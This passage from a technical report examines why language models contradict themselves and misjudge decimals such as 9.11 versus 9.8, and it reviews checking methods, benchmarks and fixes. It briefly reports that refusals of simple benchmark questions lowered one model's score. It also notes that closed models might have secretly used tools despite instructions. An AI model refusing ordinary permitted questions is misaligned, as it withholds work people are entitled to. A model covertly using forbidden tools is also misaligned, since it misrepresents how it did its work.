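independent ones. Take 300 runs made up of 30 questions with ten tries each. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If ρ is 1, as it is at temperature 0, they are worth 30, and the limit is nearly 10%. A test with no errors gives no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count the different questions and ignore the repeats. For the same reason, new pairs are worth more than extra tries at old ones.

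### Four ways to check a chain of thought

Whatever the method, the checker usually starts by splitting the chain of thought into steps. A chain of n steps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, which is 91 pairs for 14 steps and 4,950 for 100.

#### Human readers

People can use context to tell a claim from a guess, but reading long reasoning tires them. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find errors in a chain of thought. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to the statements supporting them. Participants also focused on different parts of the text, such as the opening plan, key results or passages where the model repeated itself. Readers like these could easily miss a contradiction between two ordinary-looking steps that are far apart.

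False alarms by human readers often come from an unclear definition of a contradiction. A reader may count an idea raised only as a possibility, or a mistake that is explicitly corrected in the same reply. Having two people label the same replies independently at least shows how large this problem is.

#### Comparing steps in pairs

Natural language inference models are a cheaper option. They estimate whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A program can run such a model on every pair of steps and flag the pairs it classifies as contradictory.

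Comparing steps two at a time misses contradictions that involve three statements. "9.11 is larger than 9.8" and "9.80 is larger than 9.11" conflict only if 9.8 and 9.80 are the same number, and the chain may state that in another step or not at all. False alarms are likely when a model works through separate cases, since "suppose x is 2" and "suppose x is 3" look incompatible out of context. A chain of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, so a program that wrongly flags 1% of pairs will produce about 50 false alarms in a consistent chain of that length.

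Researchers also use these models to compare several replies to the same question, which measures disagreement between replies, not contradiction within one. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of this kind, which try to predict from ten sampled replies whether a model's answer is wrong. They kept the reasoning steps unchanged and either replaced the final answer with the correct one or deleted the sentences that announced it. The performance of several detectors changed substantially, so these detectors had relied more on the answers than on the reasoning.

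Deleting the final answer is also a good check on a program meant to find conflicts between steps, because its results should stay about the same. Replacing the answer isn't a good check, because it can create a real contradiction, as when the steps lead to 9.11 and the experimenter inserts 9.8 as the final answer.

#### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can read the whole chain at once, follow written definitions and take corrections into account, but researchers have to measure its reliability for each task. When Liu and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a judge, it scored slightly worse than a program that flagged every reply.

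Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) used a judge on a much larger scale in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They gave six open models a total of 48,000 simulated failures in cloud software and asked them to trace the alerts back to the faulty component. A language model then labelled the flaws in the reasoning using a list of 16 types, and people rated the quality of its labels. Detailed lists like this help a judge separate faults that a label such as "bad reasoning" would lump together, and let researchers test which faults accompany a wrong diagnosis.

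The steps that a judge wrongly flags as contradictions tend to be wrong, unsupported or doubtful, but they do not conflict with anything else in the text. A judge may also miss a contradiction if it makes the same mistake as the model it is judging. For example, a judge that treats 9.11 as larger than 9.80 might dismiss "9.80 > 9.11" as a typo.

#### Translation into logic

The strictest method translates the steps into formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Suppose a reply states that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, that 9.8 equals 9.80, and that 9.80 is larger than 9.11. Writing a, b and c for 9.11, 9.8 and 9.80, this becomes

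a > b, b = c, c > a

No three numbers satisfy all of these, so the reply contradicts itself. The solver can show this without knowing the numbers' values. If the translation also includes the values, the solver will reject a > b even without the other statements, since 9.11 is not larger than 9.8. The tester would then count a wrong but consistent reply as a contradiction.

Chen and colleagues use a solver called Z3 for a related purpose, to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. A language model first splits the text into sentences, sets aside those that make no checkable claim, and identifies which earlier statements each remaining step depends on. It then translates the step and those statements into formulas. A separate tool checks facts against web sources. In one of their examples, a model states that the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 and therefore calculates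 2025 − 1992. The launch was actually in 1990, but the calculation follows from the stated date, so only the fact-checker can find the error.

To find contradictions, a program has to check that the earlier statements are compatible before it checks whether a step follows from them. In classical logic, contradictory statements imply everything, so if a step depends on both "9.11 is larger" and "9.8 is larger", a solver will accept any conclusion.

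Most of the remaining errors come from translating the steps into formulas. A language model may correct a faulty step as it translates, which hides the contradiction. It may also overlook a statement that a step depends on, so that a sound step appears unsupported. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models found 90% of such statements. They treat their program's flags as suggestions for a user to confirm and acknowledge that formal logic cannot capture some steps.

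### Avoiding contradictions and spotting them

A model's ability to avoid contradicting itself is easily confused with its ability to notice its own contradictions or to spot contradictions in a text it is given. A model that does well at one of these may not do well at the others. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, for example, a small DeepSeek model usually recovered from arithmetic errors that the researchers had inserted, but rarely from wrong conclusions it had reached itself.

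An experimenter could compare the last two abilities by using the same texts for both. They would collect contradictory replies from one model, along with an equal number of consistent ones. The model would then check each reply twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new conversation that doesn't reveal its source. Without the consistent replies, a model that reported a contradiction every time would get a perfect score.

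Existing benchmarks mostly test one ability each. AbductionBench measures contradictions in a model's own reasoning and checks whether the model corrects them. Two other benchmarks supply the contradiction, either in a worked solution or in the facts of a question.

### Contradictions in a model's own reasoning

AbductionBench consists of 27 datasets in which a model has to find the best explanation for evidence such as a set of symptoms or the clues in a detective story. Salimi and colleagues tested eight models on 50 questions from each dataset. On the 21 datasets that supply all the evidence at the start, they sampled three replies per question at temperature 0.7, both with and without a written chain of thought. A language model split each chain into steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then scored each step 1 if a later step contradicted it without acknowledging the contradiction, and 0 otherwise.

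Chains that ended in a wrong answer had more of these contradictions from the first steps, before that answer had appeared. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign in the text that a chain will reach a wrong answer.

The counting method may produce part of this pattern. In a chain of ten steps, nine later steps could contradict the first, but only the tenth could contradict the ninth. Early steps are therefore more likely to receive a 1, especially in long chains. Longer chains were also less accurate in this study. The researchers compared right and wrong chains within each dataset, but a fair test would also compare chains of the same length.

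The judge may also be counting things that aren't contradictions. The paper illustrates the finding with a wrong solution to a story about a stolen book. The solution starts by naming a boy called Rusty as the most likely thief, interprets every clue to fit, and concludes that Rusty did it. Salimi and colleagues describe the fault as an unsupported premise that the model never revisits. But no later step conflicts with that premise, so by their own definition the argument is wrong but not contradictory.

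The judge counted three unresolved contradictions in GPT-5.6-Luna's four steps of reasoning about the department store murder, where the model described one man as a likely suspect and then named another. Three is the maximum for four steps, because nothing comes after the last step to contradict it. Yet the printed reasoning is mostly doubts and open questions, such as whether a suspect was really seen entering the fitting room.

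For this measure, the judge receives the reasoning steps but not the question or the final answer. It can therefore miss cases where the steps correctly support 9.8 but the final answer is 9.11, one of the main forms of the 9.11 contradiction. Without the question, it also cannot determine whether the numbers were meant as decimals or version numbers.

GPT-5.6-Luna explicitly corrected itself in 1 of 684 chains. If its printed reasoning is only a summary, it may omit some corrections, which would make resolved contradictions look unresolved.

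Salimi and colleagues read random samples of the judge's output and revised its instructions, but they did not measure its accuracy systematically. Their count of early contradictions is therefore not yet reliable, though it is a reason to study them further.

### Contradictions inserted into correct solutions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, avoided uncertain labels by having GPT-4o insert errors of specified types into correct solutions to mathematics problems. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, and in 758 of them the solution contains a step that contradicts another. These solutions average 14.2 steps, of which 1.6 are faulty.

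In one problem, the task is to find the value of x³ − 2x + 1 given that x² − x − 1 = 0. The solution correctly derives x² = x + 1 and rewrites the expression as x² + x − 2x + 1. In the altered version, the next step replaces x² with x − 1, which contradicts the earlier result and changes the final answer from 2 to 0.

The researchers tested 25 models. Some were process reward models, which are trained to grade each step of a solution, and the others were general language models instructed to do the same. The table shows some of the results for the contradictory solutions. The overall score is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying good steps and one for faulty ones.

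| Model | Faulty steps flagged | Good steps accepted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-Preview-32B | 62.4% | 88.8% | 72.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.5% | 87.6% | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 54.5% | 91.6% | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 84.3% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.1% | 77.0% | 65.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B (process reward model) | 13.4% | 95.2% | 55.0 |
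| MetaMath-13B | 0.7% | 97.8% | 47.4 |

The human score of 85.0 appears to come from one volunteer who checked 50 solutions. The effective floor is about 47, which a program would score by accepting every step. MetaMath-13B scored roughly that by flagging almost nothing.

In an average solution, GPT-4o flags about 1.2 of the 1.6 faulty steps. It also flags about 2 of the 12.6 good ones, so only about three in eight of its flags are correct.

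This matters for anyone who uses a judge to estimate how common contradictions are. If h is the share of faulty steps that the judge flags and f is the share of good steps that it flags by mistake, the true rate of faulty steps can be estimated as

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (h − f)

For GPT-4o, h is 0.743 and f is 0.157. If it flagged 20% of the steps in a new set of solutions, the estimated true rate would be only about 7%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new text, which is uncertain because inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. When contradictions are rare, even a good judge can produce more false alarms than correct findings. This would happen at the 0.75% rate that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode off if the judge wrongly flagged one reply in 100.

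Some of the inserted errors are artificial. The altered step in the algebra example begins with the words "Incorrectly substitute", so a model could find the fault without comparing any steps. Five volunteers checked 10% of the benchmark and judged over 92% of the alterations to be correct and reasonable. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

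A higher score at finding faulty steps did not mean that a process reward model chose correct answers more often, either. In a separate test, each model picked the best of eight solutions to a problem. Math-Shepherd-7B picked a correct one 83.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 83.3%, although their overall scores on the benchmark were 47.0 and 65.5. Picking correct answers and finding contradictory steps therefore need separate tests.

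### Contradictions in the question

The contradiction can also be in the facts that a model receives. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open-weight models simple chains of rules. The real prompts used random labels, but a typical question looked like this:

> If X0 then X1. If X1 then X2. If X2 then X3. If X3 then X4. If X4 then X5. X0 holds. X2 is false. Is X5 true?

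The model had to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The rules imply that X2 is true, but the question also states that it is false, so the researchers counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. They put the conflicting statement before or after the rules and added between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules.

Most models had almost no trouble with consistent chains, even those 128 steps long, and irrelevant rules caused problems for only some models. With a contradiction, the instruction-tuned models scored close to zero, including one with 24 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. The reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. Some of them did better with the contradiction at the start, others with it at the end.

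These scores do not show that the instruction-tuned models failed to detect the contradiction. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when statements conflict. A model could detect the conflict and still answer "True" because the chain leads to that answer. That answer is valid in classical logic, since contradictory statements imply everything. The instruction-tuned models also had room for only a short reply, so they had to find the conflict without writing out the steps.

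A model that always answered "True" would get much the same results. It would score 100% on the consistent chains, with or without irrelevant rules, because the correct answer to all of them was "True", and it would score zero on the contradictory ones. The benchmark therefore has the same weakness as a decimal test in which the shorter number is always larger.

The number of trials also limits the precision of the scores. Each model received 40 contradictory questions at each level of irrelevant rules. In the original experiments with small models, the researchers stopped testing a model once its accuracy fell below 95%, so a model that failed at the first level answered only 40 contradictory questions. Under the researchers' method for calculating confidence intervals, a model that scored zero out of 40 could have a true success rate of up to about 9%.

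A fairer version would tell the model how to respond to conflicting statements. It would also include consistent chains where the right answer is "False", and chains with a missing rule, where the right answer is "Indeterminate" even though nothing conflicts. Asking the model to name the two conflicting statements would show whether it found the contradiction or was just unsure.

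## How often do current models still fail simple questions?

The best models of late 2026 answer nearly all simple questions correctly, but most still get some of them wrong on some tries. These failures are surprising given the models' strongest results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. It also reports that models from several companies failed when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

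### Direct tests of the decimal question

There is little evidence about 9.11 itself. In Opper's large poll on 9.11 versus 9.9, 41 of the 48 votes went to 9.9. The seven wrong votes came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 Nano, Mistral Small and GLM 4.7 Flash, which are mostly old or small models. Claude 3 Haiku's response also gave 9.11 as larger by 0.21, which is the result you get if you borrow 1 from the whole-number part when subtracting and forget to reduce that part. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all chose 9.9.

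Two smaller polls included newer models. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all correctly answered no. In Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?*, all four models polled correctly answered yes. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 were in both polls, so a constant lean towards yes or no cannot explain their answers. In its explanation for the second poll, Grok 4.3 wrongly called the 9 in 9.90 the hundredths digit instead of the tenths digit, but this did not contradict its answer.

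*AI Roundtable*, tmfnk's description of the polling tool, says that each model answers independently and without a system prompt (standing instructions a developer can add). But the polls collect only one answer per model, so they cannot measure how often any model fails. Even if all four models in a poll had the same error rate, four correct answers would be consistent with a rate as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

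As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the 9.11 versus 9.8 question on GPT-6, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Their error rates on it are therefore unknown and cannot be inferred from scores on other tasks. The August 2026 survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* still lists the wrong comparison among the most pervasive failures, but gives no failure rate for it.

### Comparing and calculating with harder numbers

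*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading 2025 models on nine numerical tasks, with 500 problems each. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions. The models were prompted to give only the answer and not to use a calculator or other tools.

The researchers tested the models on three tasks: finding the largest or smallest of two to five numbers, sorting such a list, and choosing the interval that contains a given number. They left out the easier task of simply comparing two numbers because they considered it nearly solved. The table shows the range of exactly correct answers across the models.

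| Task | Reasoning at the highest setting | Little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest | 99.2–100% | 95.8–100% |
| Sorting | 99.0–100% | 95.6–100% |
| Choosing the interval | 99.8–100% | 76.0–99.6% |
| Addition and subtraction | 84.0–98.4% | 50.0–82.2% |
| Multiplication | 27.8–97.8% | 13.6–23.2% |
| Division | 31.6–91.4% | 6.6–21.8% |
| Mean | 63.4–73.8% | 33.2–55.8% |
| Standard deviation | 7.0–34.4% | 2.2–4.4% |
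| Powers and roots | 5.6–46.8% | 2.2–3.4% |

Kreitner and colleagues describe addition as almost perfectly solved, which looks odd next to these figures. Their main score gives partial credit, roughly for the share of leading digits that are correct before the first error. If y is the right answer and ŷ is the model's, the score is

−log₁₀(|ŷ − y| / (|y| + |ŷ|)) / 15

with a maximum of 1. A sum that first goes wrong around the thirteenth digit scores about 80%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 79.1% for addition on this measure, although only half of its answers were exactly right.

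*AI-rithmetic* reports that every frontier model it covered became less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. Many of the errors involved close carries, where a column adds up to 9 and the model wrongly carries a 1, or adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry it. These errors were largely independent, so each additional close carry lowers the chance of a right answer.

Reasoning helped much more with calculation than with comparison. GPT-5 got 14.2% of products exactly right when it wrote about 20 tokens per problem, and 97.8% when it wrote about 8,700. On the largest-or-smallest task, its accuracy rose only from 98.8% to 100%.

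These results are encouraging but do not settle whether models still fail on 9.11 versus 9.8. Kreitner and colleagues chose many lists whose numbers share their leading digits, and the numbers vary in length, so some pairs may resemble 9.8 and 9.11, but the results do not separate those pairs from the rest. GPT-5's 98.8% means six wrong answers in 500, and anywhere from none to all six could have involved such pairs. The researchers also could not check whether the closed models secretly used tools, so they treat those scores as upper bounds. These models are no longer the newest, and neither is GPT-4.1, which Yuchi and colleagues tested on mixed notation.

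### One success in k tries, or k successes

An accuracy of 98% can describe a model that slips occasionally on any question, or one that always fails the same 2% of questions. Two measures help to tell these apart. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share that it answers correctly on all k. If every try is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

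pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.98 and k = 4, pass@4 is over 99.9999% and pass^4 is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so the model gets at least one of its four attempts wrong on about one question in 13. If it instead always failed the same 2% of questions and no others, both measures would be 98%.

Kelly and colleagues estimate these measures from six tries per question. If c of the six are right, pass^4 for that question is the share of all possible groups of four tries that contain no mistake:

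pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. If five of six answers are right, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain no mistakes, so one wrong answer lowers the question's pass^4 to 33%.

### Humanity's First Exam

The exam, which researchers at Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. The correct answer may differ within a family. Of the questions, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. They cover skills such as counting objects, reading signs, sorting lists, editing strings of letters and following formatting rules.

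Kelly and colleagues gave the questions to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without tools or a system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each final answer with a reference answer. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 values for a family's four questions. It estimates the chance that all 16 tries are right. The last two columns show this score for families on mathematics and symbols and for those on vision.

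| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 93.7% | 79.1% | 93.3% | 67.9% |
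| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% | 87.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 91.8% | 76.4% | 86.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 88.4% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 67.6% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 42.0% |
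| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 75.8% | 44.7% | 69.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models get 96% to 98% of single tries right but average 85.8% on family pass^4. Small differences between models grow under this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Refusals, which count as failures, account for part of the gap. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% on family pass^4.

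#### Steady failures and occasional ones

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were independent, a 97.8% success rate would produce 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time. Its actual family score is higher, at 92.4%, because its failures fall on the same few questions. Its pass@4 is 97.9%, hardly above its pass^4, so it almost always fails about 2% of the questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions it failed only sometimes.

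Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of ability. Their main evidence is that the top 12 models score 99.3% to 100% on family pass@4. But that measure requires only one right answer in 16 tries across a family of four questions, so a model could fail three of the questions every time and still get full credit.

The distribution of failures within question families provides better support. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results on similar pairs of decimals were just as uneven.

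#### Mostly mistakes of seeing

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors are misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed.

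Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes after reading one failed reply for each model and question. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases, but people only spot-checked the labels. The shares reflect weak models more than strong ones, because GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite produced about a third of the wrong answers.

Reasoning length affects scores on text questions much more than scores on vision questions. The table shows each model at its highest reasoning setting. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's average reasoning length fell from 204 tokens to 14. Its score on mathematics and symbols fell from 98.3% to 57.2%, while its vision score fell from 90.2% to 83.7%. The effect varies by model, though, and Gemini 4 Neon's overall score barely changed between settings.

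#### How simple are the questions?

Four people tried each seed question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and at least three had to solve it for the family to stay in the exam. People answered the remaining seeds correctly 90.8% of the time. Twelve models scored higher on single tries, although their scores also cover the variants, which people never attempted. Nobody tested whether a person would get 16 out of 16, which would happen about 21% of the time if each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right.

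The hardest categories also differed between people and models. Across all 315 candidate seeds, people did worst on mathematics and symbols (76%) and best on vision (84%). Models showed the opposite pattern on the final seeds, scoring 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on vision. The comparison is equally uncertain on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, because its human score comes from only nine people. They scored 83.7%, while the top model in June 2026, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%.

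The biggest limitation of Humanity's First Exam is its question selection. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five recent models failed it at least once in four tries, and each variant also had to make at least one model fail. When they cut the families from five questions to four, they usually dropped a variant that an audit had flagged or one that models passed especially often. Suppose a team tried 10,000 easy questions and kept the 300 that caused a failure (invented figures). A 2% error rate on those 300 would be little help in estimating the error rate on the other 9,700. The researchers do not report how many candidates the models answered without a mistake, so readers cannot calculate an error rate for easy questions in general.

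The question selection affects some models more than others. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the filter did not target their mistakes. GPT-5.5 was one of the five models used for filtering, which probably lowered its family score (51.7%).

The exam also doesn't show how often current models get the 9.11 versus 9.8 comparison wrong. Five of its families deal with mathematical ideas such as magnitude, comparison and units, but the paper gives no results for decimal comparisons.

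#### Right steps with a wrong answer

The exam captured self-contradiction only incidentally. The judge found 132 failures in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, as ChatGPT's Voice mode did when counting the e's in "seventeen". The smallest, fastest models accounted for 111 of the 132 failures.

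Those 42 cases do not give a contradiction rate, because the judge checked only wrong answers and would have missed any replies that contradicted themselves but ended correctly. The grader scored only the final answer and received no internal reasoning.

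## What makes these errors rarer?

Users and developers can change the prompt, the software that runs the model, or the model's training. Any of these changes may fix the comparison without removing the contradiction, or make the reply consistent but still wrong.

### Changing the prompt

A user could add these instructions to the question:

> These numbers are ordinary decimals. Write both with the same number of decimal places and compare them. Name the larger number only after that.

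Telling the model that 9.11 and 9.8 are numbers rules out software versions and dates, so it helps only if the error comes from misreading the question. The evidence from 2024 is mixed. ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves once users added "in terms of numerical value", but Goodside still got the wrong answer when he specified real numbers.

Writing 9.8 as 9.80 makes the comparison easier, because both numbers then have two digits after the decimal point. In Transluce's tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made errors only when the number of decimal digits differed. Padding won't help a model that tends to answer "yes", as Gemma did. For such a model, "Which is larger, 9.11 or 9.8?" is a safer question than "Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?"

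The third sentence is meant to prevent the contradiction. If a reply doesn't open with 9.11, correct working won't contradict the opening. But the model may still arrive at 9.11 before it writes any steps and give it as the final answer, which would contradict correct working.

Reasoning models often work in this order without being told to. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* prints a reply in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rewrote 0.9 as 0.90 before naming 8.9 as larger than 8.11. A single reply can't show how often the model succeeds, but it shows that even a model this small can make the comparison when it writes out the steps.

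More reasoning uses more tokens and doesn't always improve accuracy. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 got slightly better at finding the largest or smallest number when it used 585 tokens per problem instead of 20. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* tested Gemini 3 on a range of number tasks at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. At the higher setting, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers longer than those the survey classed as familiar. On familiar lengths, it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and the higher setting used about 21 times as many tokens. The gain on long numbers was about 29 percentage points for arithmetic and digit operations but only 9 for a group of tasks that included comparison.

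### Using a calculator or code

A model with access to tools can have another program compare the numbers. It writes code such as `Decimal("9.8") > Decimal("9.11")`, and the software around it runs the code and adds the result, `True`, to the text. The model then continues its reply from there.

Calling a tool fixes the comparison whenever the model makes the right request. Kreitner and colleagues point out that the model must first recognize that it needs the tool, then write the request correctly and wait for the result. A model that is confident that 9.11 is larger may never make the request. The model also has to know what the numbers mean, because a decimal comparison gives the wrong order for software versions.

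Yang and colleagues add that calling a tool for every number would slow a model down, and they regard handling numbers without help as a basic ability. This supports improving the model, but someone who needs a reliable answer now still benefits from a calculator. The 2026 survey recommends tools where reliability matters most, such as in comparing medical doses, where a misread decimal could be fatal.

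Tool use alone doesn't prevent contradictions. A model can say that 9.11 is larger, get the correct result from a calculator, and still conclude that 9.11 is larger. Developers can make this less likely by having the model call the tool before it names either number. They can rule out a conflicting final answer by having software, rather than the model, copy the result into the reply.

### Taking a majority vote

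Another option is to sample several replies and keep the most common final answer. If each reply is right with probability p and the replies are independent, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each independent reply has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among five replies is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 32% of the time. With 25 replies, these figures are about 85% and 15%. Voting therefore makes errors rarer when the model usually gets the question right, but more common when it usually gets it wrong.

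Majority voting doesn't always help a model with good average accuracy, because some pairs of numbers are harder than others. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote among five answers raises accuracy to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, so the average falls to 58%.

Taking a vote among five replies doesn't help at temperature 0, because the replies should all be identical. Varying the question is more useful. Comparing how often a model answers yes to a question and to its reverse cancels out a bias towards yes, but it won't correct a model that consistently misreads decimals.

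Voting also ignores the reasoning. The reply that the user finally sees may belong to the majority and still contradict itself.

### Checking the steps afterwards

A second pass can examine the whole reply before the user sees it. The checker may be another model or the same one in a new conversation. Suppose that it rejects a share h of wrong replies and a share f of right ones. If a share p of the original replies was right, the share of accepted replies that is right is

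p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h))

Suppose 90% of a model's replies are right, and a checker rejects 75% of the wrong replies and 15% of the right ones. About 97% of the accepted replies are then right, though the checker rejects 21% of all replies. If it rejects only 15% of the wrong replies, the accepted replies are no more accurate than the originals. This can happen when the checker makes the same mistakes with decimals as the model.

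A checker that looks only for contradictions needs just one fact about decimals, that 9.8 equals 9.80. It can catch a reply that calculates 9.80 > 9.11 and then gives 9.11 as the larger number. But it will miss the error in a reply that consistently treats .11 as greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

A model that must make its reply consistent could correct the final answer to 9.8, but it could also delete the correct calculation and keep 9.11. An ordinary program is better at checking simple comparisons. It can find every statement of the form "a > b" in the reply, compare the numbers as decimals, and return any false statements to the model. This addresses both the contradiction and the wrong answer, as long as the program also checks the final answer and the numbers are decimals.

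### What *Number Cookbook* found about training

*Number Cookbook* tests 17 tasks, such as addition, finding the larger number and counting digits. It pairs each task with the number formats that suit it, from whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, which makes 41 combinations. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions for each task and length, with numbers of up to 100 digits in the easier tasks. They tested models from 2023 and 2024 without letting them use tools or write out their reasoning.

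One result is directly relevant to 9.8 and 9.11. The models were better at picking the larger of two whole numbers when both had the same length and shared their first digits than when their lengths differed. People would find the pairs with shared digits harder. The researchers suggest that models may compare numbers digit by digit and have trouble using their lengths, which would make numbers that are already lined up easier to compare.

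They then trained models of 0.1 to 3 billion parameters from scratch to see which design choices helped. Tokenizers that give each digit its own token worked best for adding whole numbers, adding decimals and multiplying whole numbers. Tokenizers that group up to three digits into one token worked worst. The gap was smaller in larger models, but it did not reverse.

The position encoding, which tells a model where each token is in the text, affected how well the models handled longer numbers. With RoPE, the type used in Llama, a model trained to add numbers of up to eight digits solved almost all eight-digit problems but none with nine digits. Its answers were often too short. ALiBi, which reduces attention between distant tokens, did better on longer numbers, as did leaving out the position encoding. The researchers think RoPE lets a model learn a shortcut based on length.

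Adding zeros to make numbers equally long also improved addition, for both whole numbers and decimals. Writing the digits in reverse order helped too, but combining the two methods added little. Both seem to work by helping the model line up the digits, which is also why writing 9.8 as 9.80 helps.

#### Changing an existing model

Most developers want to fix a model that has already been through expensive training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 800 steps on a mixture of all their tasks. The table shows how often different versions of the model gave the exact sum of two decimals.

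| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | 1–4 digits | 5–8 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned | 96% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned with one token per digit | 33% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned without a position encoding | 37% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned with one token per digit, whole-number parts reversed and no position encoding | 81% | 38% |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped, but changing the tokenizer or position encoding during fine-tuning made the model worse than the original. The researchers think the changes disrupted what it had already learned. Developers therefore can't easily fix a trained model by switching to a tokenizer that would have helped from the start.

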